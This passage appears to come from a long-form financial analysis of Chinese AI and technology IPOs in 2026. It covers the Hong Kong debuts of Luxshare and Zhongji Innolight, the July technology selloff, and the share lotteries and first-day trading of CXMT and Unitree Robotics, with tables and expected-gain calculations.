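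Reports differ on the closing price. Chan gives HK$57.35, a fall of 9.4%, while 东方财富网's article on the debut gives HK$62.30, a fall of 1.6%. 中财网's *立讯精密港股上市首日跌9.6%* (2026) gives the day's largest fall as 9.6%, which is compatible with either figure. All three put the shares below the offer price.

Comparing the two sales explains a good deal about subscription multiples. Momenta's retail multiple was about 109 times Luxshare's, and the difference has three parts:

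- Momenta had 4.4 times as many applicants.
- The average application was six times as large, at HK$1.16 million against HK$194,000.
- The public portion was about a quarter of the size, HK$589 million against HK$2.43 billion.

Multiplied together, these give the factor of 109. Most of the gap came from larger applications, which borrowing makes easy, and from a smaller supply of shares. The number of people applying also differed, but by much less.

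Good average returns in the past can also mislead someone who applies for every IPO. Luxshare's applicants received HK$51,300 of shares on average, eighteen times as much as Momenta's. If Luxshare closed at HK$57.35, the average recipient had lost about HK$4,800 on paper, while the average Momenta applicant could have made at most HK$280. Economists call this the winner's curse: investors get few shares in popular IPOs and all they asked for in those that better-informed investors avoid.

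Several smaller companies did worse. Rigol Technologies, which makes electronic measuring instruments, and Beijing TRT Healthcare each lost more than 30% on their first day. Reconova, an AI company whose sale had closed on the same day as Momenta's, lost 3%. The terminal operator Yongkang Holdings called off its listing days before trading was due to begin, even though retail investors using borrowed money had applied through 17 brokers for 6,370 times the shares on offer, a far higher multiple than Momenta's.

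Some recent debuts had still gone very well. 中新经纬 listed first-day gains of 51% for the caviar producer Xunlong, 104% for a drug developer and 368% for the insurance platform Baige Online. The biggest winners on that list were not AI companies.

Steven Leung of the broker UOB Kay Hian gave Chan two reasons for the weak week. The first was that six-month lock-ups were ending, so many companies that had listed in the winter, especially AI companies, were hurrying to sell more shares through placings. Biren completed its first placing the day Momenta began trading. The second was that investors in Asia and the United States were taking profits on AI shares.

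Luxshare's own prospects may have mattered too. Chen (2026), in *Luxshare's weak HK debut highlights investor skepticism over AI transition*, links the poor start to doubts about the company's long-term plan to move beyond its work for Apple. Mainland trading that day gives this reading some support, since Luxshare's shares fell in Hong Kong while the ChiNext index of growth companies in Shenzhen was up more than 4% and chip shares were surging.

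The price would probably have fallen further without support from the banks. Banks in a Hong Kong IPO commonly sell up to 15% more shares than the company initially offers. If the price then falls, they buy the extra shares in the market, which supports the price. If it rises, they instead use an option to buy new shares from the company at the offer price.

Luxshare Precision's *Partial Exercise of the Over-allotment Option* (2026) reports that the sale included 57.5 million extra shares. Goldman Sachs, the bank in charge of stabilising the price, had bought 45 million shares in the market by 31 July, more than all retail applicants had received. It paid between HK$50.95 and HK$63.25, so at some point in July the shares traded 19% below the offer price. The company issued the remaining 12.5 million. Such support must stop within 30 days of the last day for applications, and it ended on 5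 August. Two weeks later the shares traded at HK$59.00, still 7% below the offer price, according to etnet (2026).

### The effect of an existing mainland price

Luxshare could hardly have matched MiniMax's first-day gain of 109%, even in a better week. Its A-shares had traded in Shenzhen since 2010, so investors could already see the market price. The new Hong Kong shares, known as H-shares, carry a claim on the same profits as the A-shares.

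A company without listed shares has no such reference point. Its banks estimate what investors might pay, and they usually aim low so that the sale succeeds. The share price then adjusts on the first day of trading, sometimes by several hundred per cent. Existing A-shares remove most of that uncertainty. The company sets its offer price a little below the mainland price to attract buyers, and that discount roughly limits the first-day gain.

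Luxshare's offer price was 12% below its Shenzhen close on the day before the listing. If the H-shares had risen to the mainland price, buyers would have gained just under 14%. The equivalent gain for Innolight would have been about 24%. H-shares often stay well below the mainland price, and the gap can last for years, because investors cannot convert them into A-shares to sell in Shenzhen and currency controls keep the two groups of investors largely apart.

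A gain far above the ceiling is unlikely because investors can buy the company's A-shares instead. If Luxshare's H-shares had doubled, a fund in Hong Kong could have bought the A-shares through Stock Connect for little more than half the price. Investors who wanted new MetaX or Biren shares had no such alternative.

The supply of shares also differed. Luxshare's H-shares made up only 5% of the company, about the same as MetaX's free float nine months after it listed. But nearly all the rest of MetaX was locked up, while most of the rest of Luxshare was A-shares that already traded actively. A small number of eager buyers could therefore push up MetaX's whole market value, but the buyers of Luxshare's H-shares were a small group compared with the investors who set its price in Shenzhen.

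An existing A-share price also exposes new buyers to losses that have little to do with the offering. The company sets the offer price some days before trading starts, so if the A-shares fall in the meantime, the discount shrinks or disappears before buyers can sell. This risk became important in late July.

An existing mainland listing also helps explain weak retail demand. People borrow a million Hong Kong dollars for an IPO in the hope of a large, quick gain, and a possible 14% before costs is much less tempting than the 109% MiniMax delivered. But Momenta had no mainland shares to hold its price down, and its first-day result was disappointing too. A poor market contributed to both.

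### The July fall in technology shares

Accounts of the July fall give different figures because they use different indices and starting dates. The CSI 300 index covers 300 large companies in Shanghai and Shenzhen from all industries. It lost 9.6% in July, its worst month since January 2016, according to International Business Times' *China's AI IPOs Fail To Lift A Slumping Stock Market* (2026). The STAR 50, Shanghai's technology index, lost 25.9% over the calendar month. The same article gives a 30% fall for the STAR 50, measured from its mid-July peak.

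The STAR 50 fell 25.9% over July and ended the month 30% below its peak, so it must have risen by about 6% in the first half of the month. At the peak it was about 74% higher than at the start of the year. It ended July still up 21.7% for the year, which left people who had bought in January with a good profit. Anyone who bought a fund tracking the index at the peak lost almost a third of their money in about two weeks.

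Hong Kong's AI shares began falling before the mainland's. Z.ai and Biren peaked in late June, about three weeks before the STAR 50. American chip shares were also falling by early July. 每日经济新闻 reported a fourth day of losses on 7 July, with Intel down more than 7% and the memory-chip maker Micron down 6%. Momenta and Luxshare therefore listed in a market that was already weakening, while mainland investors kept buying for another week.

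International Business Times attributes the fall mainly to a worldwide selloff in shares of AI infrastructure suppliers. China Money Network, in its report on Innolight's debut, mentions concerns about stretched valuations and growing competition among suppliers. Both explanations fit the pattern of losses, since technology shares had risen much further than the rest of the market and then fell almost three times as far as the CSI 300.

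The supply of new shares is a weaker explanation, though it probably played some part. Momenta, Luxshare and Innolight together raised HK$83.6 billion in July, more than twice the monthly average for all Hong Kong IPOs in the first half of the year. But the month's IPOs in Shanghai, including CXMT's, raised only about a twentieth of what investors traded there on an average day. That comparison is imperfect because turnover counts the same money many times. A shortage of cash in China also would not explain why chip shares fell in New York.

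State-backed funds bought about $9 billion of shares, and many companies announced buybacks, but prices kept falling. Innolight listed in Hong Kong in the last days of July, soon after CXMT's very successful debut in Shanghai.

### Zhongji Innolight

Innolight makes optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back so that data can travel through glass fibre. AI data centres need large numbers of them to connect their processors. Innolight is the world's largest supplier of these devices by revenue and one of Nvidia's major suppliers. China Money Network's *Zhongji Innolight Raises $6.81 Billion in Hong Kong Listing* (2026) reports first-quarter revenue of 19.5 billion yuan, almost triple the figure a year earlier, and profit of 6.32 billion yuan, up from 1.69 billion. The offer price valued the whole company at more than HK$1.1 trillion, or about 39 times its annualized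 first-quarter profit. This was expensive, but unlike Z.ai or MiniMax, Innolight was already earning a great deal from AI.

Zhongji Innolight sold 54.5 million H-shares for HK$53.4 billion ($6.8 billion), in Hong Kong's largest offering since Alibaba's secondary listing in 2019. Including this sale, offerings in the city had raised more in 2026 than in all of 2025 (Tjaardstra, 2026, *Zhongji Innolight raises $7bn on HKEX as IPO momentum continues*).

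Innolight set a maximum price of HK$1,010 and then cut it to HK$980. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, compared the lower price with the previous Friday's Shenzhen close of 1,046.51 yuan, or HK$1,211.99. The discount was 19%, considerably more than Luxshare's.

The larger discount did not attract a rush of retail money. While the sale was still open, The Standard reported that the public portion was 9.17 times oversubscribed and that brokers had lent HK$55.99 billion for applications. The public portion was HK$5.5 billion, a tenth of the offering at the maximum price. The loans equal 10.17 times that amount, so the newspaper's multiple seems to count only borrowed money. TechNode's *Zhongji Innolight raises $6.8 billion in Hong Kong IPO* (2026) describes retail demand as strong. It was strong in absolute terms, since the loans alone were about six times the total applications for Luxshare,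 but they were less than a quarter of the applications for Momenta, which raised about a ninth as much as Zhongji Innolight.

Innolight's shares opened at HK$971 on 30 July, slightly below the offer price, and were down 8% at HK$902 later in the morning, according to China Money Network's *Zhongji Innolight IPO Debuts Weakly in Hong Kong Amid Semiconductor Stock Retreat* (2026). 中金在线's *港股光通信股走弱 中际旭创上市首日跌近9%* (2026) listed losses of about 7% for the chipmaker Hua Hong and for Cambridge Technology, another optical supplier, when Innolight was down 8.9%.

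The 5% fall that many reports mention was also an intraday figure. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) had already published it around noon, Hong Kong time. Yap (2026) reports in *Chinese optical parts maker Zhongji Innolight makes lacklustre trading debut* that by the close the shares had recovered to about HK$960, 2% below the offer price.

Innolight's Shenzhen shares lost nearly 9% that day, after falling 12% earlier in the session. The H-shares therefore held up better than the A-shares, which narrowed the gap between them. The discount spared the new shareholders much of the loss. The exchange also allowed short selling and options on the H-shares from the first day, so traders could bet against them. This tends to restrain a new share's price in both directions, because short sellers can sell during a surge and have to buy back later.

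Zhongji Innolight's *Announcement of Final Offer Price and Allotment Results* (2026) warned that a few shareholders held much of the stock, so even a small number of trades could move the price substantially. Luxshare had given the same warning. Innolight's price rose after the first morning, and it closed at HK$1,015 on 26 August, 3.6% above the offer price, according to The Standard's *Chinese optical part maker Zhongji Innolight raises extra 794b via greenshoe option*.

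The banks then bought all of the nearly 8.2 million extra shares from the company at HK$980, which brought it another HK$7.94 billion. At Luxshare, they had bought most of the extra shares on the market as it fell. A retail investor who received shares in both companies and held them until late August, before the autumn decline in Hong Kong's large new listings, would have had a small gain on Innolight and a somewhat larger percentage loss on Luxshare.

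## CXMT: the largest sale and the July lottery

Three days before Innolight's weak start in Hong Kong, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) began trading in Shanghai and closed at more than five times its offer price. Over 9.4 million accounts had applied for the shares. CXMT raised 66.6 billion yuan (about $9.8 billion), more than any other company in this wave of listings. It was also very profitable, while many of the others were still losing money.

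### Memory chips and the shortage

CXMT, based in the eastern city of Hefei, makes dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory where phones, computers and servers keep the data they are using. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron dominate the world market. CXMT came fourth in the last quarter of 2025 with 7.67% of sales, according to industry data in Ma and Tao (2026), *CXMT debuts with record A-share IPO, boosting confidence in China’s semiconductor capabilities*.

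Processors that run AI models need a great deal of DRAM because they repeatedly read the model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers. If the memory is too small or too slow, expensive processors sit idle. Many AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of DRAM chips stacked beside the processor. When manufacturers move production lines to HBM, they make less ordinary DRAM, so the price of memory for phones and laptops rises too.

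CXMT benefited mainly from the higher price of ordinary DRAM. In its listing document, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026), it attributes the worldwide shortage since late 2025 partly to AI and partly to the large manufacturers reassigning capacity. It also says that AI customers brought in a fairly small part of its revenue. In the autumn, CXMT was still preparing to make HBM. 陳 (2026), in *長鑫存儲季度利潤540億 上市後首份業績亮眼*, reported a plan to start mass production of one type, HBM3E, within two months.

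The shortage turned CXMT's losses into profits. The company lost 16.3 billion yuan in 2023 and 7.1 billion in 2024, then earned 1.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of 61.8 billion. In the first half of 2026 it earned 77.6 billion yuan on revenue of 150.3 billion, and in the third quarter another 54.4 billion on revenue of 118.7 billion, according to 每日经济新闻's *多方资金加仓长鑫科技* (2026). Its operations generated 254.8 billion yuan of cash in those nine months, almost four times what it raised in the IPO.

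陳 gives a gross margin of 89.53% for the third quarter. That implies a gross profit of about 106 billion yuan, roughly twice the profit attributable to CXMT's shareholders. Taxes and research spending explain some of the difference. Much of the rest probably belonged to outside investors in two large subsidiaries, which CXMT controls through voting agreements although it owns less than a third of each.

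Profits like these may not last. The price of DRAM varied between $1.78 and $7.89 per gigabyte from 2015 to 2025, and the whole industry lost money in the last downturn. CXMT warned investors that large price rises could not continue indefinitely, because its competitors were building new factories and expensive memory could reduce demand for phones and computers.

### The offer price

At 8.66 yuan a share, CXMT was worth 579 billion yuan, or 309 times its 2025 profit. The industry average was 76 times, and CXMT had to publish a warning about the difference. But CXMT forecast a profit of 50 to 57 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, and if the second half matched that, the company's value would be less than six times its profit for the year.

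Brokers thought the shares were worth far more than the offer price. 央视新闻's *长鑫科技，刷新A股纪录* (2026) reported one broker's four scenarios, which valued the company at 1 trillion, 1.5 trillion, 2.3 trillion and 4.25 trillion yuan. The lowest valuation was 73% above the company's value at the offer price.

The institutions' bids did not reflect these estimates. More than 150 funds run by High-Flyer, the hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng of the AI developer DeepSeek, bid 8.78 yuan a share, according to *CXMT’s mega IPO draws frenzy from retail investors to DeepSeek founder’s fund* (Liu, 2026). That was 1.4% above the final price. Shanghai's rules reward bids close to everyone else's, so the bid is evidence that High-Flyer wanted shares and guessed well what others would bid, but it is little evidence of what High-Flyer thought CXMT was worth.

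### Half the shares for retail investors

CXMT initially offered 6.69 billion new shares, a tenth of the company, for 57.9 billion yuan. An option allowed its banks to sell 15% more, which brought the total to 7.69 billion shares and 66.6 billion yuan. The banks sold all the extra shares to retail investors at once, and two other transfers enlarged the public portion further:

| Source of the public portion | Shares |
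|---|---|
| Initial public portion | 669 million |
| Shares set aside for strategic investors but not allotted to them | 1,677 million |
| Extra shares under the 15% option | 1,003 million |
| Clawback from institutions | 502 million |
| Final public portion | 3,851 million |

Retail investors got half of the shares, far more than is usual on the STAR Market, and paid 33.4 billion yuan. Institutions that took part in the bidding paid 18.8 billion. Another 14.4 billion came from strategic investors, including state pension funds, insurers, CXMT staff and business partners such as the carmaker NIO.

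CXMT had set aside half of the initial offering for strategic investors, and they took only a quarter. This was the only sign of weaker demand among professionals. The institutions in the bidding ordered 1.24 trillion shares, about 463 times their portion before the clawback, compared with 244 times for the public. Mutual funds, pension funds and insurers received 0.18% of what they ordered and other institutions 0.12%, according to CXMT's *网下初步配售结果及网上中签结果公告* (2026). A retail entry had a 0.47% chance of winning.

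CXMT's IPO was larger than the chipmaker SMIC's in 2020, with or without the extra shares, according to the two companies' exchange filings. SMIC raised 46.3 billion yuan before its extra shares and 53.2 billion with them. Even before its extra shares, CXMT raised about twice the 29.5 billion yuan it needed for the projects in its prospectus. Liu (2026), in *CXMT surges 472% on debut to become most valuable mainland China-listed firm*, called the IPO the biggest ever, while some accounts ranked it second on the STAR Market, behind SMIC's. The lower ranking probably comes from the 29.5 billion yuan figure.

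### Why individuals applied

Luo Yi, a 60-year-old investor from Sichuan, applied for 86,000 shares on the morning of 16 July. She told Liu that she knew little about the semiconductor industry. Her account manager had said such a large sale could offer better odds than most mainland IPOs. Kevin Chen, a 35-year-old employee of a state-owned company in Shanghai, also applied, and said that in mainland IPOs "winning an allocation [usually] means making money".

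Luo expected good odds and Chen expected a first-day gain, and the recent record supported both. Neither reason depended on memory chips. Applicants paid nothing unless they won, so studying the company would hardly have changed their decision to apply.

Luo's application was also typical in size. CXMT's *网上发行申购情况及中签率公告* (2026) lists 9,428,778 valid accounts and 816.92 billion shares applied for, an average of about 86,600 shares per account. Her application for 86,000 shares contained 172 entries, each requiring 5,000 yuan of Shanghai-listed shares. Luo knew little about chips, but she must have held at least 860,000 yuan (about $127,000) of Shanghai-listed shares.

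Public investors applied for 244 times the shares on offer to them, a low multiple for a technology IPO in Shanghai. After the clawback the multiple was 212, compared with 2,750 for Moore Threads and 2,986 for MetaX. *长鑫科技网上发行中签率刷新科创板历史纪录* (胡, 2026) reports that CXMT's allotment rate of 0.471% was the highest in the STAR Market's history. The display maker Everdisplay had held the record since 2021, at 0.303%. In four other mainland IPOs between January and March 2026, the rate ranged from 0.017% to 0.049%.

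CXMT's oversubscription multiple was low because its public portion was so large, worth about eight times MetaX's entire IPO. If CXMT had kept to its initial public portion of 669 million shares, the same applications would have produced a multiple of about 1,220. More than nine million accounts entered the IPO, but judging by multiples alone would make it look like one of the least popular in the wave.

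### What an application was worth

A winning entry of 500 shares cost 4,330 yuan. At the first day's closing price of 49 yuan it was worth 24,500 yuan, a gain of 20,170 yuan before trading costs. The expected value of Luo's application follows in two steps:

- expected number of wins: 172 × 0.47141739% = 0.81
- expected gain: 0.81 × 20,170 yuan = about 16,400 yuan, or $2,400

Her 172 entries gave her a better chance of winning at least once than the roughly 56% they would have given her in an ordinary random draw. The Shanghai exchange numbers each applicant's entries consecutively and then draws the final digits of the winning numbers. Four of the winning endings for CXMT were 188, 438, 688 and 938, which are 250 apart. Any run of 250 consecutive numbers therefore contained a winner, and a run of 172 had a 69% chance of containing one. Longer winning endings raised this to about 72%. Anyone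 with 1.25 million yuan in Shanghai shares could enter 250 times and was certain to win.

A single CXMT entry had an expected gain of 95 yuan, about the same as for Moore Threads (88 yuan) or MetaX (122 yuan). The odds of winning were about thirteen times better, but a winning entry gained much less because 500 CXMT shares cost so little.

The big difference was how many entries a person could make. MetaX's initial public portion was at most about 8 million shares, and the limit of one-thousandth of that portion allowed even a rich investor only about sixteen entries, for an expected gain of just under 2,000 yuan. Luo could use all 172 of her entries for CXMT. Because of its size, the CXMT IPO was worth about eight times as much as MetaX's to an investor like her, and her account manager's advice was sound.

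Entering the lottery was free, but it required holding shares that could lose value. If Luo owned the minimum of 860,000 yuan in Shanghai shares and they fell by 9.6% in July, as the CSI 300 index did, she lost about 83,000 yuan, five times her expected gain from CXMT. People who already owned shares had good reason to apply, but buying shares just to qualify was hard to justify.

At the first close, retail investors' allotments were worth a total of 155 billion yuan more than they had cost. That gain is more than twice the total CXMT raised, and the company could have received much of it by selling the shares at a higher price.

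### The first day

CXMT opened on 27 July at 49.50 yuan, up 471.6% from the offer price. By midday it was at 54.65 yuan, up 531.06%, and investors had traded 122.1 billion yuan of its shares, according to Xinhua's *China's memory chipmaker CXMT surges 531 pct in record-breaking debut* (2026). It closed at 49 yuan, up 465.82%, with turnover for the day of more than 140 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's memory chipmaker CXMT surges 465.82 pct on debut* (2026). No mainland share had previously exceeded 100 billion yuan in daily turnover.

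CXMT's market value of 3.28 trillion yuan (about $480 billion) made it the most valuable company on the mainland exchanges, ahead of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. But only 4.5 billion shares, worth 221 billion yuan or 6.73% of the company, could be traded.

Lottery winners started the day with 86% of the tradable shares. Mainland rules don't allow investors to sell shares on the day they buy them, so hardly any share can have changed hands twice. Turnover of 140 billion yuan at around 50 yuan a share means investors sold about 2.7 billion shares, or 60% of the float. Institutions could sell only 652 million of those. Lottery winners must therefore have sold at least roughly half of their shares on the first day, which suggests that many of them never intended to invest in CXMT.

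The people who bought from them paid a price that valued CXMT at about 11 times its annualized first-half revenue, a small fraction of the ratios that Moore Threads and Z.ai had reached at their peaks. The first close valued CXMT at about 31 times its annualized first-half profit forecast. Actual profit was 36% above the top of that forecast, so the shares were cheaper relative to profit than buyers could have known.

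### The price up to December

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Above the offer price | Value of one winning entry | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July, close | 49.00 yuan | 466% | 24,500 yuan | 3.28 trillion yuan |
| 31 July, during the morning | 60.00 yuan | 593% | 30,000 yuan | 4.01 trillion yuan |
| 27 August, midday | 59.05 yuan | 582% | 29,525 yuan | 4.01 trillion yuan |
| 3 November, close | 38.80 yuan | 348% | 19,400 yuan | 2.63 trillion yuan |
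| 4 December, close | 39.30 yuan | 354% | 19,650 yuan | 2.67 trillion yuan |

CXMT's shares rose in their first week while most technology shares were falling. Global Times' *Chinese chip giant CXMT’s market capitalization briefly surpasses 4 trillion yuan* (2026) reported a price of 60 yuan on 31 July. The shares were close to that level again in late August, when the company issued the last of the new shares under the 15% option. The price stayed above 8.66 yuan throughout, so the bank in charge never needed to support it, according to 财联社's *长鑫科技，市值再度站上4万亿元* (2026).

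CXMT's shares fell in the autumn despite good results. On 16 October the company forecast a nine-month profit of 131 to 132.5 billion yuan, which *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit* (Li, 2026) attributed to AI demand and the resulting memory shortage. The shares were down 6.5% on the next trading morning, according to *CXMT Forecasts Up to 132.5 Billion Yuan in Nine-Month Profit* (EconoTimes, 2026). They lost another 7% on 3 November, when shares across the AI hardware industry fell, and closed at their lowest price since listing, according to *长鑫科技收盘股价，创上市以来新低* (上海证券报, 2026).

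By 4 December the company was worth about 15 times its annualized nine-month profit, half the ratio at the first close. The ratio had fallen even though profits had grown, as one would expect if investors thought memory prices were near their peak. CXMT itself expected its gross margin to stay stable in the fourth quarter and had signed long-term supply contracts with several large customers.

Analysts' estimates from the time of the listing varied in accuracy. The bank Nomura set a target price of 116 yuan (Shi, 2026, *CXMT shares soar after blockbuster IPO*), about three times the December price. Huaxi Securities expected the market value to settle between 2 and 3 trillion yuan, and in December it was within that range.

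To support its share price, CXMT announced a buyback of 1 to 2 billion yuan on 31 October, and within days its chairman proposed raising this to between 2.5 and 5 billion. Even the maximum was less than 0.2% of CXMT's market value, though nearly 3% of its float at listing. Large investors were also buying. Between 19 November and 2 December, the combined holdings of the ten largest owners of tradable shares grew from 270 million to 420 million shares. Morgan Stanley, UBS and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority joined that list, which also included two private individuals with about 1.4 billion yuan of shares each.

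Every lottery winner who still held shares on 4 December had a large profit. Investors who bought at the first day's close had lost 20%, those who bought at midday that day had lost 28%, and those who paid 60 yuan had lost 35%. The institutions still had 1.52 billion shares locked up until late January 2027, and the release of those shares will enlarge the float by about a third.

### Did the sale drain money from other shares?

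Chinese investors often complain that large IPOs "draw blood" from the market, because people sell other shares to pay for the new ones. Caixin raised this possibility in July, calling CXMT's IPO a test of the market's liquidity. Strategic investors had paid by 13 July, the public applied on 16 July, and lottery winners and institutions paid 52.2 billion yuan on 20 July. The STAR 50's 30% fall began in the same weeks, so the timing seems to fit.

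The sums were too small to explain such a fall. Applicants made 1.63 billion entries, so they must have held at least 8.2 trillion yuan of Shanghai shares. Even if the winners had sold old shares to cover their entire bill of 33.4 billion yuan, they would have sold only 0.4% of that total. State-backed funds also put nearly as much money into the market during the fall as CXMT took out.

AI shares in Hong Kong and chip shares in New York had also started to fall before anyone paid for an allotment. On the morning of the CXMT application, 每日经济新闻 reported in a headline that memory shares had plunged in New York overnight although the wider US market had risen. The worldwide selloff in AI hardware explains the falls in all three markets better than CXMT's IPO, which could hardly have caused the drop in New York.

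The argument is stronger when applied to the start of trading, because investors spent over 140 billion yuan on CXMT on 27 July, more than twice what the company raised, and some of them probably sold other chip shares to do so. But the lottery winners and institutions who sold to them could put that money back into the market. If buyers had been selling other memory companies' shares to buy CXMT, those shares should have fallen most. Instead, several of them rose sharply along with CXMT on 31 July, and GigaDevice, a chip designer, gained the maximum the exchange allows in a day. GigaDevice is an imperfect test because it owns 1.6% of CXMT, but the other two companies that Global Times listed as reaching their daily limits, TWSC and Wuxi Taiji Industry, are not among CXMT's largest shareholders.

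Some investors may have sold early to have cash ready for CXMT, though nobody has published figures that measure this. This selling may have made the fall somewhat worse but is unlikely to have been a main cause.

A more direct transfer of money was due in December, when CXMT was to join the STAR 50 after the close on the 11th. Funds that track the index have to hold its members in proportion to their weights, so unless they receive new money from investors, they can buy CXMT only by selling some of their other technology shares.

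## Unitree: the hardest shares to obtain

On 10 August 2026, two weeks after CXMT began trading, investors entered the lottery for shares in Unitree Robotics, a maker of humanoid and four-legged robots. Unitree drew applications from 9.78 million accounts, slightly more than CXMT's 9.43 million, but had far fewer shares to sell. Its lottery had 19,414 winning entries, compared with 7.7 million for CXMT.

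### The company

Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in Hangzhou in 2016. According to *Unitree vs. Shein* (Gordon, 2026), the company's robots became famous in China by dancing at the Spring Festival Gala, the country's most-watched television broadcast. Unitree sells small four-legged robots to consumers, heavier ones for industrial inspection and rescue work, and humanoids mostly to universities and research institutes. It makes most of the core parts itself, including motors and controllers.

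Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025, or 32.4% of the world total, according to prospectus figures in Xinhua's *Unitree's STAR Market debut shines light on China's humanoid robot industry* (2026). That implies a world total of only about 17,000.

Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *Unitree’s shares surge 460% on Shanghai market debut, validates China’s hard-tech path* that Unitree's sales grew from 159 million yuan in 2023 to 1.7 billion in 2025, and that the company went from a loss of 18 million yuan to a profit of 591 million. The profit figure excludes one-off items, mainly a large charge for shares granted to staff. With those items included, Unitree earned about 278 million yuan in 2025. Valuations of the company can differ by a factor of two because some use the higher profit figure and others the lower.

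### Approval in 73 days

The Shanghai exchange accepted Unitree's application on 20 March 2026, and its listing committee approved it on 1 June. The exchange's review took 73 days, which DealStreetAsia's *When will the music stop for China's AI listing boom?* (2026) calls the fastest approval in the STAR Market's history. The CSRC registered the IPO in early July, 104 days after the application, and trading began on day 152. Liu and Zhang attribute the speed to a new pre-review procedure, which lets companies settle questions with the exchange before they formally apply.

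Investors could learn nothing about the shares' value from the quick approval. Yan (2026) wrote in June, in *Why China's tech firms could be in for a rude IPO surprise*, that "a listing path is not a valuation endorsement."

### The offer price

Unitree sold 40.4 million new shares, a tenth of the company, at 150.80 yuan each. It raised 6.1 billion yuan (about $900 million), 45% more than the 4.2 billion it needed for its planned projects. The price valued the company at 61 billion yuan.

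The issue announcement in 中国证券报 (2026) shows how closely institutions copied one another under Shanghai's bidding rules. After the underwriter discarded the highest 3% of bids, the rest had a median of 152.39 yuan and a weighted average of 152.15 yuan. About 95% of the remaining accounts had bid at least the final price. A few had bid far less, as low as 15.20 yuan, and received no shares. The highest bid of all was 154.88 yuan, and two weeks later the shares opened at seven times that price.

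Even at 150.80 yuan, the shares weren't cheap by ordinary measures. That price valued the company at 219 times its 2025 profit, or 103 times excluding one-off items, while the average for Chinese makers of general machinery was 39. It was also 36 times 2025 revenue, compared with an average of 20 for UBTech and Dobot, the two Hong Kong-listed robot makers used for comparison in the announcement, both of which were losing money. Unitree and its underwriter warned that the shares could fall below the offer price and told investors to avoid blind speculation.

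A fifth of the shares went to strategic investors, including the national social security fund, investment arms of three state-owned energy and telecoms groups, and an investment firm linked to Tencent. The AI developer DeepSeek bought 140.8 million yuan of shares and agreed to hold them for three years, according to the allotment list in China Securities Journal. DeepSeek and Unitree also signed a memorandum on joint research.

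### The lottery

The public portion started at 6.47 million shares, and the clawback raised it to 9.71 million. Investors applied for 53.6 billion shares, which was 8,289 times the public portion before the clawback and about 5,500 times after it, so about one entry in 5,500 won. 重庆商报's *中签率0.01809759% 打新难度创了新高* (2026) reported that the allotment rate of 0.0181% was the lowest in the STAR Market's history. CXMT's allotment rate had set the record high less than a month earlier.

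| | CXMT, July | Unitree, August |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that applied | 9.43 million | 9.78 million |
| Entries | 1.63 billion | 107 million |
| Average entries per account | 173 | 11 |
| Winning entries | 7.7 million | 19,414 |
| Allotment rate | 0.471% | 0.018% |
| Cost of a winning entry | 4,330 yuan | 75,400 yuan |
| Gain on a winning entry at the first close | 20,170 yuan | 347,100 yuan |
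| Expected gain per entry | 95 yuan | 63 yuan |

The size of the sale explains nearly all of the difference between these rates. Almost everyone applied for nearly as many Unitree shares as the rules allowed, as is usual in a free lottery. Each account could apply for at most 6,000 shares, or twelve entries, and the average account made eleven. If every account had applied for the maximum, the initial multiple would have been about 9,070, not much above the actual 8,289.

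Gasgoo's *Making 200,000 Yuan on a Single Winning Lot?* (2026) described the allotment rate as fewer than two winners in every 10,000 accounts. But the rate applies to entries, and most accounts had several, so close to twenty in every 10,000 accounts won.

Unitree's shares were the hardest to obtain in this wave of listings, and its lottery was one of the least valuable to enter. An investor with the full twelve entries had about a one in 460 chance of winning and an expected gain of about 750 yuan. Luo Yi, the Sichuan investor who made 172 entries for CXMT, had an expected gain of about 16,400 yuan from that application, more than twenty times as much. Even an investor with only enough Shanghai shares for twelve entries in each lottery had a higher expected gain from CXMT, at about 1,140 yuan.

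Before Unitree's debut, people on social media were talking about making 200,000 yuan from one winning entry, an estimate based on the average first-day gain of mainland IPOs that year. 重庆商报 spoke to some of the applicants. Mr Yang, an investor from Chengdu who was optimistic about the robot industry, planned to sell all his shares once they reached his target price and pay for a Xiaomi car in full. He kept quiet about his win online because he was afraid that colleagues would envy him and relatives would ask for loans. Another winner, who called herself Kaka, had won about five earlier lotteries. She planned to sell most of her 500 shares and keep 100 in case she later regretted selling.

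Another applicant, Xiao Li, had promised to buy milk tea for everyone who liked his post if he won. The post got nearly 20,000 likes, and he was relieved when he lost. A winning entry would have given him about 17 yuan per cup at the first day's close.

### The first day

Reports of the debut on 19 August give two different gains. The shares opened at 1,100 yuan, 629.44% above the offer price, and closed at 845 yuan, up 460.34%. First-day gains for the other listings are also measured at the close. Morning headlines used the higher figure, and DealStreetAsia's article gives it alongside a market value of about $66 billion. That value fell from 445 billion yuan to 342 billion by the close. The opening price was the peak, and the shares had not returned to it by early December.

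Investors traded 23.16 billion yuan of Unitree shares that day, or 85.28% of the free float, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Price "Halves"* (2026). The free float was about 30 million shares, or 7.4% of the company. About 25.7 million shares changed hands at an average price of roughly 900 yuan, so the typical buyer had lost 6% by the close.

Buyers could not resell shares on the same day, so nearly all of these shares came from people and institutions that had bought at the offer price. Institutions held about two thirds of the float. Even if they sold everything they were allowed to, lottery winners must have sold more than half of their shares that day. Mr Yang's plan to sell quickly seems to have been common. The pattern matches CXMT's debut, although the two companies had very different businesses and profits.

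### A lottery winner and a buyer at the peak

Gains measured from the offer price and losses measured from the peak are easy to confuse. With the offer price indexed to 100, Unitree's shares opened at 729 and closed the first day at 560. At that close, a lottery winner was up 460%, while someone who had bought at the opening price was down 23%. A 40% fall from the peak would bring the shares to 437. The second investor would have lost heavily, but the shares would still be worth more than four times what the lottery winner paid.

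ABC News' *AI and robotics drive an IPO boom in China* (2026) reported that by Friday 28 August Unitree's shares were more than 40% below their debut-day peak. They closed that day at about 585 yuan, 47% below the peak.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Offer price = 100 | Lottery winner | Buyer at the opening price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August, open | 1,100 yuan | 729 | +629% | 0% |
| 19 August, close | 845 yuan | 560 | +460% | −23% |
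| 28 August, close | about 585 yuan | 388 | +288% | −47% |
| 15 October, lowest price | 404.03 yuan | 268 | +168% | −63% |
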